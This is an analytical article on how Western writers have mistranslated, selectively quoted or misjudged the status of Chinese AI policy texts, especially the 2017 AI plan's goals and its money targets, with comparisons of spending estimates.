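# Western misreadings of Chinese AI policy and the case for specialist analysts

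## Chinese AI policy documents and the ways they can be misread

Chinese AI policy consists of the laws, rules, plans and official statements that the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government use to promote and control artificial intelligence. The authoritative texts are in Chinese, but most Western readers see an English translation, a summary of a translation, or a sentence quoted from a summary. Specialists dispute several of the most influential readings. Some of these overstate Chinese ambitions and some understate them.

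A phrase from April 2025 shows how the same Chinese words can become two different claims in English. On 25 April Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, spoke about AI to the Politburo, the small group of officials at the top of the Party, and the state news agency Xinhua published a summary. Xi described AI as a possible 国际公共产品. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, renders this as "international public good". Xinhua's own English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), has "global public good".

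An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that "global" in Xi's phrase "global public good" was a mistranslation of 国际, "international". Chinese has a separate word for "global", 全球, literally "whole globe", while 国际 covers dealings between nations, which need not treat all other nations alike. The contributor suggested, in what they admitted was a cynical reading, that Xi was offering good terms to countries that work with China on AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, relied on the "global" wording in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the session. He treated the phrase as borrowed directly from the Venice Statement, which an international group concerned with AI safety issued in 2024, and so as a sign that China was engaging with the worldwide safety debate. The wording matches less closely if Xi's phrase is translated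 as "international public good". The ChinaTalk contributor still found the borrowing plausible, but thought it a bigger difference that the earlier statements described AI *safety* as a public good, while Xi was talking about AI itself.

### Who issues AI policy

China's AI policy comes from both the Party hierarchy and the state hierarchy. The Party's Central Committee and its Politburo set priorities and mostly leave the detail to others. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) argued that outsiders overrate Xi's personal role in making AI policy. Xi had set broad aims, but Sheehan saw no sign of Xi directing the regulations themselves, and traced many of their provisions to academics and think tanks.

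On the state side, the National People's Congress (NPC) is the legislature, and the State Council is roughly a cabinet that oversees the ministries. The Ministry of Science and Technology had a large role in the 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and helps write its standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which mainly controls online content, has led on binding AI rules. By Sheehan's account, the CAC writes a draft, often with help from scholars attached to other ministries, and then brings in those ministries to co-sign the final text, which gives them a stake in it and makes enforcement easier. These agencies compete for influence, so "Beijing" is often too vague a name for whoever wrote a given document. Provincial and city governments carry out national policy and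 can also make rules for their own territory, but those rules are a poor guide to what applies in the rest of the country.

### What each kind of document commits anyone to do

A Chinese document's title is a poor guide to its legal force. The Library of Congress (2014) advises readers to look at who issued a document as well as its title. Lasar (2025) points out in *Pekingology*, a set of university teaching slides, that "measures" can be the title of either a State Council regulation or a ministry's rules.

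Laws, which the National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee pass, rank below only the constitution. Under the NPC's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), they override every regulation and rule. China has no general AI law, but the Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025). The article, China's highest-ranking provision on AI, commits the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, notes that the article creates no detailed compliance duties.

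The working rules rank below national laws. Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) separates administrative regulations, which the State Council makes and the premier signs, from departmental rules, which ministries make and their heads sign. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry cannot add to citizens' or companies' obligations unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order gives it grounds. The Interim Measures, China's 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public, are departmental rules. Companies have to obey them, and the Cyberspace Administration of China does take enforcement action. Legal 500 describes a nationwide campaign that began in April 2026 and whose targets included AI services that had skipped mandatory filing, or registration with the regulator. Technical standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while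 those marked GB/T are only recommended, though regulators often use them as a benchmark anyway.

Plans mainly set goals for officials to work towards, and no company breaks a rule when the country misses one. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls the 2017 AI plan "aspirational". Five-Year Plans carry more weight because the NPC approves them. On 12 March 2026 it approved the outline of the 15th, for 2026 to 2030, and passed a law on how such plans are made and carried out, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). China Policy's *Two Sessions* reports that Zhou Guangquan, a senior NPC legal official, regards the law as strictly subordinating local and sector plans to the national one. China Policy, a research firm, finds the law's provisions on accountability for unauthorised changes too vague to be effective. The 15th plan's pledge of "extraordinary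 measures" for AI and other technologies, quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), is therefore a strongly worded commitment to official effort that places no duty on anyone outside government.

Opinions, notices and decisions are policy instructions to the bureaucracy. According to Lasar, they are not law, but people treat them as law in practice. AI Plus, the State Council's August 2025 policy for spreading AI through the economy and public services, is a set of opinions. Opinions do not always rank below plans, since State Council opinions matter more than a ministry's plan. Two documents the CAC issued in 2021 show the difference between guidance and rules. In September, it and eight other bodies issued guiding opinions on algorithms, which set a general direction for policy through 2024. In December, it and three other bodies issued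 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which were binding on companies.

A draft released for comment is not legally binding. The State Council normally publishes its draft regulations, and the NPC's Standing Committee normally opens draft laws to comment for at least 30 days, so drafts are common and easy to mistake for final rules. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft of its generative AI rules that would have required providers to ensure that training data and output were "true and accurate". Sheehan analysed that draft in July 2023 and soon afterwards had to add a note that the final version was "significantly less restrictive".

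A readout, the official published summary of a leadership meeting, has no legal force, but officials study it to learn what the leader wants. The April 2025 readout came from a Politburo study session, a meeting of about two hours built around an expert's lecture. The ChinaTalk contributor says these sessions are heavily rehearsed (one lecturer reported preparing for over three months) and used to broadcast a view that has already formed. They can still influence policy. In 2021 the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its guiding opinions on blockchain. Xi's phrase "international public good", from the April 2025 session, reappeared four months later in AI Plus, as translated in Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, this time with the State Council's authority.

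Scholars' proposals are further still from law, even when they look like statutes. Researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have written a model AI law that includes licences for high-risk AI, and scholars at China University of Political Science and Law have written a rival draft, but neither has legal effect. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) carried specialists' analysis of one such proposal. Three years later, the legislature was still at the research stage, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In May 2026, the State Council's agenda called for faster work on a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), but Legal 500's guide, which covers rules in force from July 2026, records no official draft. The proposals are worth reading as forecasts because many ideas in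 Chinese regulations began with academics.

Newspaper articles carry the least authority, though the newspaper's name can make them look weightier. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) is a translation of an article by Professor Zou Zugeng in *Guangming Daily*, which the Party's Central Committee publishes. The Party journal *Qiushi* reprinted the article. Cowhig explains in the introduction that *Guangming Daily* is aimed at academics and other intellectuals, while *People's Daily* is more general and political. The article is evidence of what one professor thinks and what Party editors were willing to print, but it doesn't announce a Central Committee decision.

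The disputes over Chinese AI policy turn largely on five texts, which differ a good deal in force.

| Date | Text | Issued by | Kind and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2017 | 2017 AI plan | State Council | Plan with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
| July 2023 (in force 15 August) | Interim Measures | CAC and other regulators | Departmental rules, binding on providers |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Xinhua, for the Party leadership | Readout, no legal force |
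| 26 August 2025 | AI Plus | State Council | Opinions directing ministries and local governments |
| 12 March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | NPC, by approving the outline | National plan that local and sector plans must follow |

### Three kinds of error and one kind of dispute

A *mistranslation* is an English rendering that the Chinese text does not support. A competent reader can test for one by comparing the two sentences and judging whether the Chinese can have that meaning. "Global public good" is a borderline case. 国际 ordinarily means "international", but "global public good" is a stock phrase in English, and Xinhua's editors may have chosen it for that reason. The objection to "global" is stronger against an argument that depends on the word, as Singer's does, than against a passing mention.

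In *selective reading*, the translation is correct, but the writer leaves out other passages that change the meaning. Readers can test for this by restoring the omitted passages. A writer could misuse the April 2025 readout in either direction, by quoting Xi on the need to "win superiority in the field of AI" and dropping the paragraph on "unprecedented risks and challenges", or by doing the reverse. A translator checking either quotation would find nothing wrong with it.

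*Misjudged status* means treating a document as more or less binding or authoritative than it is. Readers can check for this by finding out who issued the text, what kind of text it is, and whether a later version has replaced it. Reading a draft as law is the obvious example, but people can also underestimate a document's authority. Sheehan complained in 2023 that foreign analysts and policymakers (Sheehan named none) often dismissed China's binding AI rules as meaningless because Xi and the Party can disregard them. They have a point, as Sheehan conceded, and Lasar notes that no Chinese court can overrule a law. But that doesn't mean companies can disregard the rules too, and the 2026 enforcement campaign suggests that they can't.

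A *disputed inference* is a conclusion about Chinese intentions, not necessarily mistaken, on which competent readers of the same text disagree. In the DigiChina forum, the independent researcher Kristy Loke concluded from the April 2025 readout that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through the adoption of AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy". Singer saw signs of "imminent regulatory action". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, thought it unclear whether Xi's words would speed anything up, because the agencies that set standards already had detailed workplans. New rules on AI ethics reviews and on companion chatbots took effect in 2026, which fits Singer's prediction but doesn't refute Wagner and Zhou, since the rules might have come anyway.

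The label is best kept for claims that have passed the checks on wording, context and status. Otherwise, an apparent disagreement about Chinese intentions may only be about the meaning of an adjective.

### A race and an arms race

Many of the disputed inferences are about racing. An *AI race* is a competition between states or companies to reach advanced AI first. Calling it an *AI arms race* makes the stronger claim that the competition is between rival states and is military or zero-sum, meaning one side gains only what the other loses. Two companies in California can therefore be in an AI race without being in an arms race.

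The April 2025 readout is decent evidence that Chinese leaders see themselves as competing, though how fierce they sound depends partly on the translation. In CSET's translation, Xi wants to "seize this critical moment and win superiority", while in Xinhua's he wants to "gain a head start and secure a competitive edge". Neither version mentions weapons, the armed forces or the United States, so the readout alone does not show an arms race. Janes, a defence publisher, finds that the 15th Five-Year Plan prioritises moving the Chinese military towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned systems. This is evidence of a military AI programme, but an arms race involves at least two states, and a Chinese document can be direct evidence only about China.

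Some writers also use the word "race" when there is no rival. In August 2025, the consultancy Trivium China suggested that China's real "AI race" was against time, because of its own demographic and economic problems. A reader who saw that phrase out of context could easily take it as a claim about beating the United States.

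## What the 2017 AI plan says, and how its goals were translated

China's State Council completed the 2017 AI plan on 8 July 2017 and published it on 20 July, with instructions for ministries and provincial governments to carry it out. The Chinese text, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (State Council, 2017), has six parts: the strategic situation, overall requirements, main tasks, resources, supporting measures and organisation. Foreign readers mostly know the plan for one goal in the second part, about China's place in AI by 2030. Triolo and Goodrich called that goal "attention-grabbing" in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). Triolo had helped to translate the goal.

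DigiChina published that translation, by Triolo, Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster and Elsa Kania, on 1 August 2017. Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo also translated the plan for the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, as *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). Both are serious attempts at a long and clumsy text, but both contain mistakes, some of which make China sound more ambitious than the original does, and some less.

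### The plan's case for AI

The State Council begins by calling AI a "new focus" of international competition. It says the major developed countries are rushing out AI strategies and competing over core technology, talent and standards, and it wants China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". It does not name the United States anywhere in the plan.

English readers miss a contrast in this passage. According to the State Council, the developed countries are trying to gain 主导权, meaning control or the dominant position, while China should seize 战略主动, the strategic initiative. DigiChina and the Foundation for Law and International Affairs both translate the first term as "the initiative" too. So the closest thing to "dominance" in the plan is a description of what China's government thinks other countries want. (Governments do sometimes credit rivals with their own ambitions, but showing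 that would take other evidence.)

The next goal is growth. The State Council calls AI a new engine for an economy undergoing difficult structural reform, and hopes it can start a growth cycle lasting ten years or even several decades. The plan's social goals combine welfare with surveillance. The State Council wants AI to improve schools, medicine, elderly care and the courts. In the same paragraph, it says AI should detect changes in the public's thinking and psychology, and calls AI irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. Later it asks for police equipment that combines video analysis with biometric identification. It also warns of risks, including lost jobs and invasions of privacy.

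The State Council claims that China ranks second in the world for scientific papers and patents and leads in speech and image recognition. But it openly admits that China trails the developed countries overall, lacks major original results, has far too few top researchers, and is well behind in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. DigiChina's translators blurred this admission by leaving out 差距较大, "the gap is fairly large", which in Chinese applies to the whole list of areas. They wrote instead that China is "lacking major original results in the basic theory, core algorithms" and the other areas. The foundation's "huge gaps" is closer, though a little too strong.

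DigiChina's translators made a worse mistake in the statement of guiding ideology. The State Council calls for "intelligentisation" (the spread of AI through society) centred on humanity's sustainable development. In DigiChina's English, intelligentisation becomes "the center of humanity's sustainable development". The translation also omits a clause about preparing for risks. These errors make the plan sound more narrowly focused on AI than it is.

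The plan then sets out four principles, two of which are in tension. Under "systems layout", the State Council praises the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on big projects. Under 市场主导, which DigiChina translates as "market-dominant", it gives companies the main role in choosing technical approaches and setting product standards, and reserves planning, policy support, regulation and ethics rules for the government. "Market-led" would be a safer translation, since a "market-dominant" company in English dominates its market. The foundation's translation, "market-oriented", is too weak.

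Civil-military integration (军民融合) is one of the plan's six main tasks, though its chapter is only one paragraph long. In it, the State Council calls for regular contact between universities, companies and the arms industry. It wants civilian researchers to join defence AI projects, military results to move into civilian use, and AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. The chapter's length understates the military's importance in the plan, because defence also comes up in the guiding ideology, in the goals for 2025 and 2030 and, more surprisingly, under the principle on open source.

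The three dated goals form a ladder:

- By 2020, China's AI technology and applications keep pace overall with the world's advanced level (先进).
- By 2025, China makes major breakthroughs in basic theory, and some (部分) technologies and applications reach a world-leading level (领先).
- By 2030, theory, technology and applications on the whole (总体) reach a world-leading level, and China becomes a 世界主要人工智能创新中心.

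DigiChina and the foundation both omit 总体 ("generally") from the 2030 goal, although the word would let China meet the goal while trailing in some areas. China Justice Observer (2017) kept it in a short English summary, as "generally". The foundation also made an error that understates the goal. The State Council wants the AI industry's competitiveness to be at an internationally *leading* level by 2030, but the foundation wrote "international advanced level", using the word from the 2020 goal.

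Dropping the word "some" from the 2025 goal does more damage, because it brings world leadership forward by five years. The headline of Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) makes this mistake, although the article itself gives the 2025 and 2030 goals more or less correctly. Lorand Laskai, then a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, made the same mistake in *Beijing's AI Strategy* (August 2017), writing that the plan would make China's AI industry a "world leader" by 2025.

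### The 2030 goal, word by word

In 世界主要人工智能创新中心, 世界 means "world", 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence" and 创新中心 means "innovation centre". 主要 is harder to translate because it can mean "main", "major" or "primary". Chinese has no articles and does not normally mark plurals, so the phrase could mean "the world's main AI innovation centre", "a major world AI innovation centre" or "one of the world's main AI innovation centres".

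English accounts of the plan appeared quickly. On the day of release, the State Council's English website published a summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), and the state newspaper China Daily ran a report by Zhang, *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (2017). The Associated Press report was McDonald's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* (2017). Kania's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), in The Diplomat, gave a rendering before DigiChina's translation appeared.

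| English wording | Source | One centre or several? |
|---|---|---|
| "the world's primary AI innovation center" | DigiChina | One |
| "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" | Foundation for Law and International Affairs | One, because of "the" |
| "premier global AI innovation center" | Kania in The Diplomat | One, the best |
| "a principal world center for artificial intelligence innovation" | McDonald | Possibly several |
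| "a global innovation center" | China's State Council, in English | Possibly several; 主要 is missing |
| "an innovation center of artificial intelligence" | Zhang | Any number; 世界 and 主要 are missing |

The plan uses 主要 to mean both "major" and "main". In the passage on competition, 世界主要发达国家 can only mean "the world's major developed countries", as DigiChina translates it, because there are several such countries. But the State Council also wants AI to become the 主要动力 of industrial upgrading by 2025, where the phrase means *the* main driving force. The word alone therefore doesn't show which sense is meant. The drafters could have made this clear by adding 之一 ("one of") or writing 首要 ("foremost"), but they did neither.

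The rest of the sentence suggests that there would be several centres. The State Council writes that reaching the goal will lay a foundation for 跻身创新型国家前列 (joining the front ranks of innovative countries), which implies a group of leading countries. But a bullet point just below calls for China to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI science and technology, which sounds more like a claim to first place.

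McDonald's "a principal world center" is therefore the best of the six, since it keeps both the ambition and the ambiguity. DigiChina's "primary" is an acceptable translation of 主要, but an English reader can't see that DigiChina made a choice. "Premier" adds a claim about rank, which is stronger with "the" than with "a". In August 2017 Kania wrote that China wanted to be *a* "premier innovation center", which could have equals. In February 2018, in The Diplomat's *China’s AI Agenda Advances*, the phrase was "the world's premier AI innovation center". The two Chinese outlets understate the goal, since "an innovation center" could describe many cities.

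"Lead the world" is a stronger claim than "world-leading level", since several countries can be at that level but only one can lead the world. The nearest phrase in the plan is 引领世界人工智能发展新潮流, roughly "lead new trends in the world's AI development", which comes at the end of the first part and has no date. DigiChina reordered it as "lead the world in new trends", and quoting only the first three words makes the promise much grander. Kania's 2018 article puts "lead the world" in quotation marks and gives it the date 2030, a combination that the plan doesn't contain.

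Other writers recast the goal as becoming the world leader in AI. Paul Mozur wrote in the New York Times, in *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017), that China planned to achieve this by 2030, and added that it aimed to overtake its rivals technologically. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, uses the phrase "unquestioned world leader". Academics repeated the claim. Angela Daly and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), cited the foundation's translation for an aim of "becoming the world leader in AI innovation", but the foundation translated the goal differently. Thilo Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), quoted "world leader in AI" as China's own claim and cited a news site.

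"Dominate" has no basis in the 2030 goal. Within a day, "dominance" had appeared in the headline of the South China Morning Post's *World dominance in three steps*, although the article itself referred only to being "the global leader". On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, went through the plan's timeline at a conference in Washington. According to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), he said that China would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025 and would "dominate the industries" by 2030. The first claim is a fair paraphrase, the second omits the plan's qualifier "some", and the third is Schmidt's own. All three present goals as forecasts.

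The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Google: China’s military plans to ‘dominate’ artificial intelligence* (2017) added a further error by attributing the plan to the military, when the State Council issued it. It also put Schmidt's word "dominate" in quotation marks as though it came from Beijing. Schmidt didn't like the term "arms race", according to Defense One. Matt Sheehan's *How China’s Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (MacroPolo, 2018) reported that senior American officers and AI entrepreneurs were also citing the plan as proof that the United States was falling behind.

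"Dominate" is a mistranslation of the 2030 goal. Chinese leaders may want to dominate AI, but that inference is disputed, and the goal is weak evidence for it.

### What the translators thought it meant

DigiChina's four translators agreed on an English text of the plan but disagreed about what to make of it. Twelve days after the plan's release, they published three commentaries alongside the translation in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017).

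Creemers placed the plan in the tradition of Chinese central planning, in which the leadership identifies a "dominant contradiction" and officials have to solve all the smaller problems that follow from it. At that time the contradiction was the gap between the nation's material needs and its productivity. On this view AI was mostly a tool for domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, and modernising the military was one goal among many. Creemers thought it would be a mistake to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination. He also called it "not a moonshot", because it was more like a wish list than a project with one clear objective. He still expected considerable resources to follow.

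Creemers added that some phrases were in the plan only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. If so, it is risky to base much on a single adjective, including 主要. The dates may deserve similar caution, since DigiChina's later retrospective, *AI Policy and China*, suggests that the people who wrote the plan might call their targets educated guesses.

Triolo and Webster thought the plan served the ambitions of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which they believed was losing influence and which would house the office promoting the plan. They expected China to be among the world leaders in several kinds of AI application by 2030, but thought private companies might achieve this without the plan's help. They also doubted that "leading in AI" was one thing, pointing out that a Chinese company could offer Chinese speakers the best language software in the world and still be unable to sell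 the same service in other languages.

Kania took the competitive passages more seriously. She argued that the plan's detailed agenda and funding made it more than rhetoric, and that China might surpass the United States. She also wrote the fullest account of the civil-military chapter. She expected the People's Liberation Army to use civilian advances for "intelligentized" warfare, though she warned that transferring breakthroughs between civilian and military settings would not be straightforward. In February 2018 she reported that Party and military bodies responsible for civil-military integration, military science and equipment had an official role in carrying out the plan. This supports her view that the military purpose was real, but doesn't show how large it was compared with the civilian purposes that Creemers emphasised.

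Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations published a different reading by Laskai, who described the plan as "old-school" central planning and as China's opening move in a global race to dominate AI. Like Triolo and Webster, he saw a science ministry trying to regain control, and he feared that another layer of bureaucracy would hurt innovation. But he thought the plan had some chance of success, comparing AI to electricity, which took decades and considerable state resources to spread.

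The principle about concentrating resources on big projects supports Laskai's reading. He doesn't mention the next principle, 市场主导, although he does note that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were already investing heavily. The plan's origins also fit his reading poorly. Kania's 2018 article suggests that the first push may have come from industry. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, proposed a state-funded "China Brain" programme in 2015, and the central authorities approved work on a national plan only in 2016, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) listed a top-down, monolithic Chinese approach as one of four myths about Chinese AI, because ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were pursuing their own interests. The plan does give the state a large role, but "old-school" understates how much it left to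 companies.

### What accounts quoted and what they left out

A short article has to leave out most of a plan this long, but the omissions matter where they all favour the writer's conclusion. The first four accounts in the table stress Chinese ambition or rivalry, and the last three are more reassuring.

| Account | Used | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| South China Morning Post, July 2017 | The three dated goals | The admitted gaps; the market-led principle; civil-military integration |
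| Laskai, August 2017 | The goals for 2025 and 2030; industrial parks; smart courts and government | The admitted gaps; the market-led principle; civil-military integration |
| Kania in Creemers and colleagues, August 2017 | Competition; the admitted gaps; "commanding heights"; surveillance; civil-military integration | The market-led principle; the warnings about risk |
| Schmidt in Defense One, November 2017 | The three dated goals | "Some" in the 2025 goal; the admitted gaps; the market-led principle |
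| China's State Council, English summary, July 2017 | The 2030 goal, without 主要; work with foreign researchers; defence uses | The passage on competition; the admitted gaps; AI's role in social stability |
| Creemers in Creemers and colleagues, August 2017 | Healthcare, transport and better government; the military as one goal among several | The passage on competition; AI's role in social stability |
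| Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, 2026 | The 2030 goal, as "a world leader" | The passage on competition; civil-military integration; the admitted gaps |

Three of the four accounts that stress ambition left out the plan's admitted gaps, which can obscure how much of the plan is about catching up. Kania, the exception, made the strongest case of any of the translators for taking Chinese ambitions seriously and also detailed the weaknesses. Ding is hard to place on either side because he wrote that the plan clearly shows an ambition to lead the world and quoted AI's "irreplaceable" role in social stability, but concluded that economic benefit was the main motive.

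All three reassuring accounts left out the passage in which the State Council describes AI as a new focus of international competition. This matters most for Transformer, a publication about AI policy, because it argues that the story of an AI race with China may rest on misconceptions about Chinese priorities. The passage is evidence against that claim, and Transformer should have included it. The omission doesn't defeat Transformer's argument, most of which concerns AI Plus and what China has done since 2017.

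China's official English coverage was only partly reassuring. In China Daily on 22 July 2017, Zhang (2017) reported that Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, had welcomed Google and Amazon to set up research centres in China. On the same day, Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reported that another vice-minister, Wang Zhigang, had called the plan a major step towards making the country "a global leader in science and technology". The State Council's English summary omits the rivalry but states outright that China should use AI in "military command, equipment and drills". McDonald's report translates the 2030 goal more accurately but doesn't mention the armed forces.

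## The plan's money targets and how the plan was carried out

The State Council set two money targets for each of the plan's three dated goals, one for a "core" AI industry and one for related industries that it expected AI to help grow.

| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | over 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | over 5 trillion yuan ($754 billion) |
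| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) | over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

All six targets are for 产业规模, "industry scale". Ding argued in 2018 that the most precise English term is "gross output", meaning everything an industry sells, to final customers and to other businesses. So the 1 trillion yuan for 2030 is money that customers would pay to AI companies in a year. The government may be one of those customers, but the State Council set no budget for the plan.

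One trillion yuan would also be implausible as a yearly budget. China's central and local governments spent 833 billion yuan on all science and technology in 2018, according to finance ministry data in Acharya and Arnold (2019), *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. Spread over the thirteen years to 2030, 1 trillion yuan would be a more believable 77 billion a year, but the target is for the industry's size in 2030, not a total over those years.

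The 2020 target was still ambitious. Ding cited the consultancy iiMedia, which put the industry's output at 10 billion yuan in 2016 and expected about 15 billion in 2017, so meeting the target would take tenfold growth in three years. Ding also warned that the line between "core" and "related" was unclear. The best guide Ding found was an earlier government plan, which counted chips, sensors, basic software and general techniques such as computer vision as core, and listed smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots separately.

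### Sales reported as spending

The mistake appeared within a day. In a Mashable article of 21 July, *China thinks it can build better AI than Google*, Pachal (2017) wrote that China was "willing to bet $150 billion" on AI, though the next sentence correctly described a $150 billion domestic industry. "Bet" is a mistranslation because 规模 can't mean spending, and the headline compounded the error by adding that China would do it "by spending tons of money".

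Some other large figures for Chinese spending did not come from the plan. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson didn't say that this was government money or research money, and never published a method. A year later Dan Wood and Bradley Bowman, writing in The Hill, compared the $70 billion, which may have covered the whole country's spending, with the $4 billion that the Pentagon alone planned to spend on AI research and development.

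Fundraising targets caused similar trouble. Axios' *A $100 billion proposal to boost U.S. AI funding* (2019) reported that Shanghai's city government planned to invest $15 billion in AI over ten years. That figure matches the target of a fund Shanghai announced in 2018, which was supposed to raise money from other investors too. The fund opened in August 2019 with a tenth of its target.

In a more recent case, Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that China was preparing a five-year, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for a national network of data centres. According to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), officials had already given that number in January 2025, as a projection of total investment. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, quoted by the news agency UNN, described it as a sum that "Beijing plans to invest". This error is smaller than Mashable's,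 because the 2 trillion yuan is at least investment, and state-owned telecoms companies would run most of the data centres. But it still attributes the total investment to the government.

### What the government was spending on research

Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, researchers at CSET, tried to estimate how much the Chinese government spent on AI research and development in 2018. China doesn't publish this figure, so they took the finance ministry's totals for research and worked out what share might have gone to AI.

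For basic research, they looked at grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such work. Using a keyword search, they found that 3.1 per cent of the money went to AI projects. The foundation's own statistics for its main programme put the share at 1.2 per cent, or 3.2 per cent with automation included. For applied research, they read the funding calls of a large state programme, the National Key R&D Programs. Of 594 sub-projects, 22 were clearly about AI, and including anything "smart", robotic or autonomous raised the count to 85. Their defence estimate was mostly guesswork. They treated science spending that the ministry hadn't itemised as possibly military, assumed that 60 per cent of it was research, and assumed that AI's share of that research was roughly the same as in civilian work.

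| Kind of research | Total in 2018 | Share assumed for AI | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 65 billion yuan | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied and experimental | 372 billion yuan | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Defence | up to 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

Acharya and Arnold had "very low certainty" in the total and asked readers to treat it only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They were much more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year, since its entire reported public research budget was about $63 billion. Their range also put China's spending at roughly the same level as that of the United States, which planned to spend about $1 billion on civilian AI research and $4 billion at the Pentagon for 2020.

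They left out government guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds, because buying shares in a company isn't research spending. They estimated these funds separately, at $2–8 billion for AI in 2018 on generous assumptions. The tops of the two ranges add up to about $16 billion, which is far below $70 billion but above Jamieson's $12 billion for 2017. Her starting figure may therefore have been reasonable, but the growth forecast is harder to defend.

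The military share is the weakest part of the estimate, because the total would be higher if the Chinese military cared much more about AI than civilian agencies did. Adding up the sums that Chinese governments announce would not give a more reliable total. In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) found it unclear how much of the announced money the authorities were actually spending, who was providing and receiving it, and what it was for.

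### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates mostly measure capital spending, such as data centres and chips, rather than research. Bank of America forecast $84–98 billion of such spending in China in 2025, including $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from internet companies, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) reported that researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected the big technology companies and the three main telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion). The telecoms operators are state-owned, so forecasters could differ on whether to count their spending as corporate or government money.

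The 2019 estimate therefore needs care when quoted today. China's science and technology budget for 2025 was 1.24 trillion yuan, about 50% more than it spent in 2018. If AI's share of research had stayed the same, public AI research would now cost very roughly $3–12 billion a year, and if the share had doubled, $6–24 billion. The figure of "tens of billions", which was very probably wrong for 2018, might therefore be right now.

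The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) says that the Party has put tens of billions of dollars into AI research, "outstripping even the U.S." The amount is plausible as a running total since 2017. To support the comparison, the piece cites China's research spending overtaking America's, at $1.03 trillion against $1.01 trillion, but those totals cover every field of research.

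Whether China is outspending the United States on AI depends on whether private investment is included. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) judged that Chinese government-led funding for AI probably exceeded American public funding, but that private investment was far lower in China. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned in 2024 that China would invest $50 billion while America invested "nothing". Ritchie Frierson (2024) objected that such comparisons leave out American companies, and the objection has grown stronger since. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That was 23 times the Chinese figure, although The Next Web (2026) notes the index's warning that private investment data probably understates Chinese spending because it misses government guidance funds.

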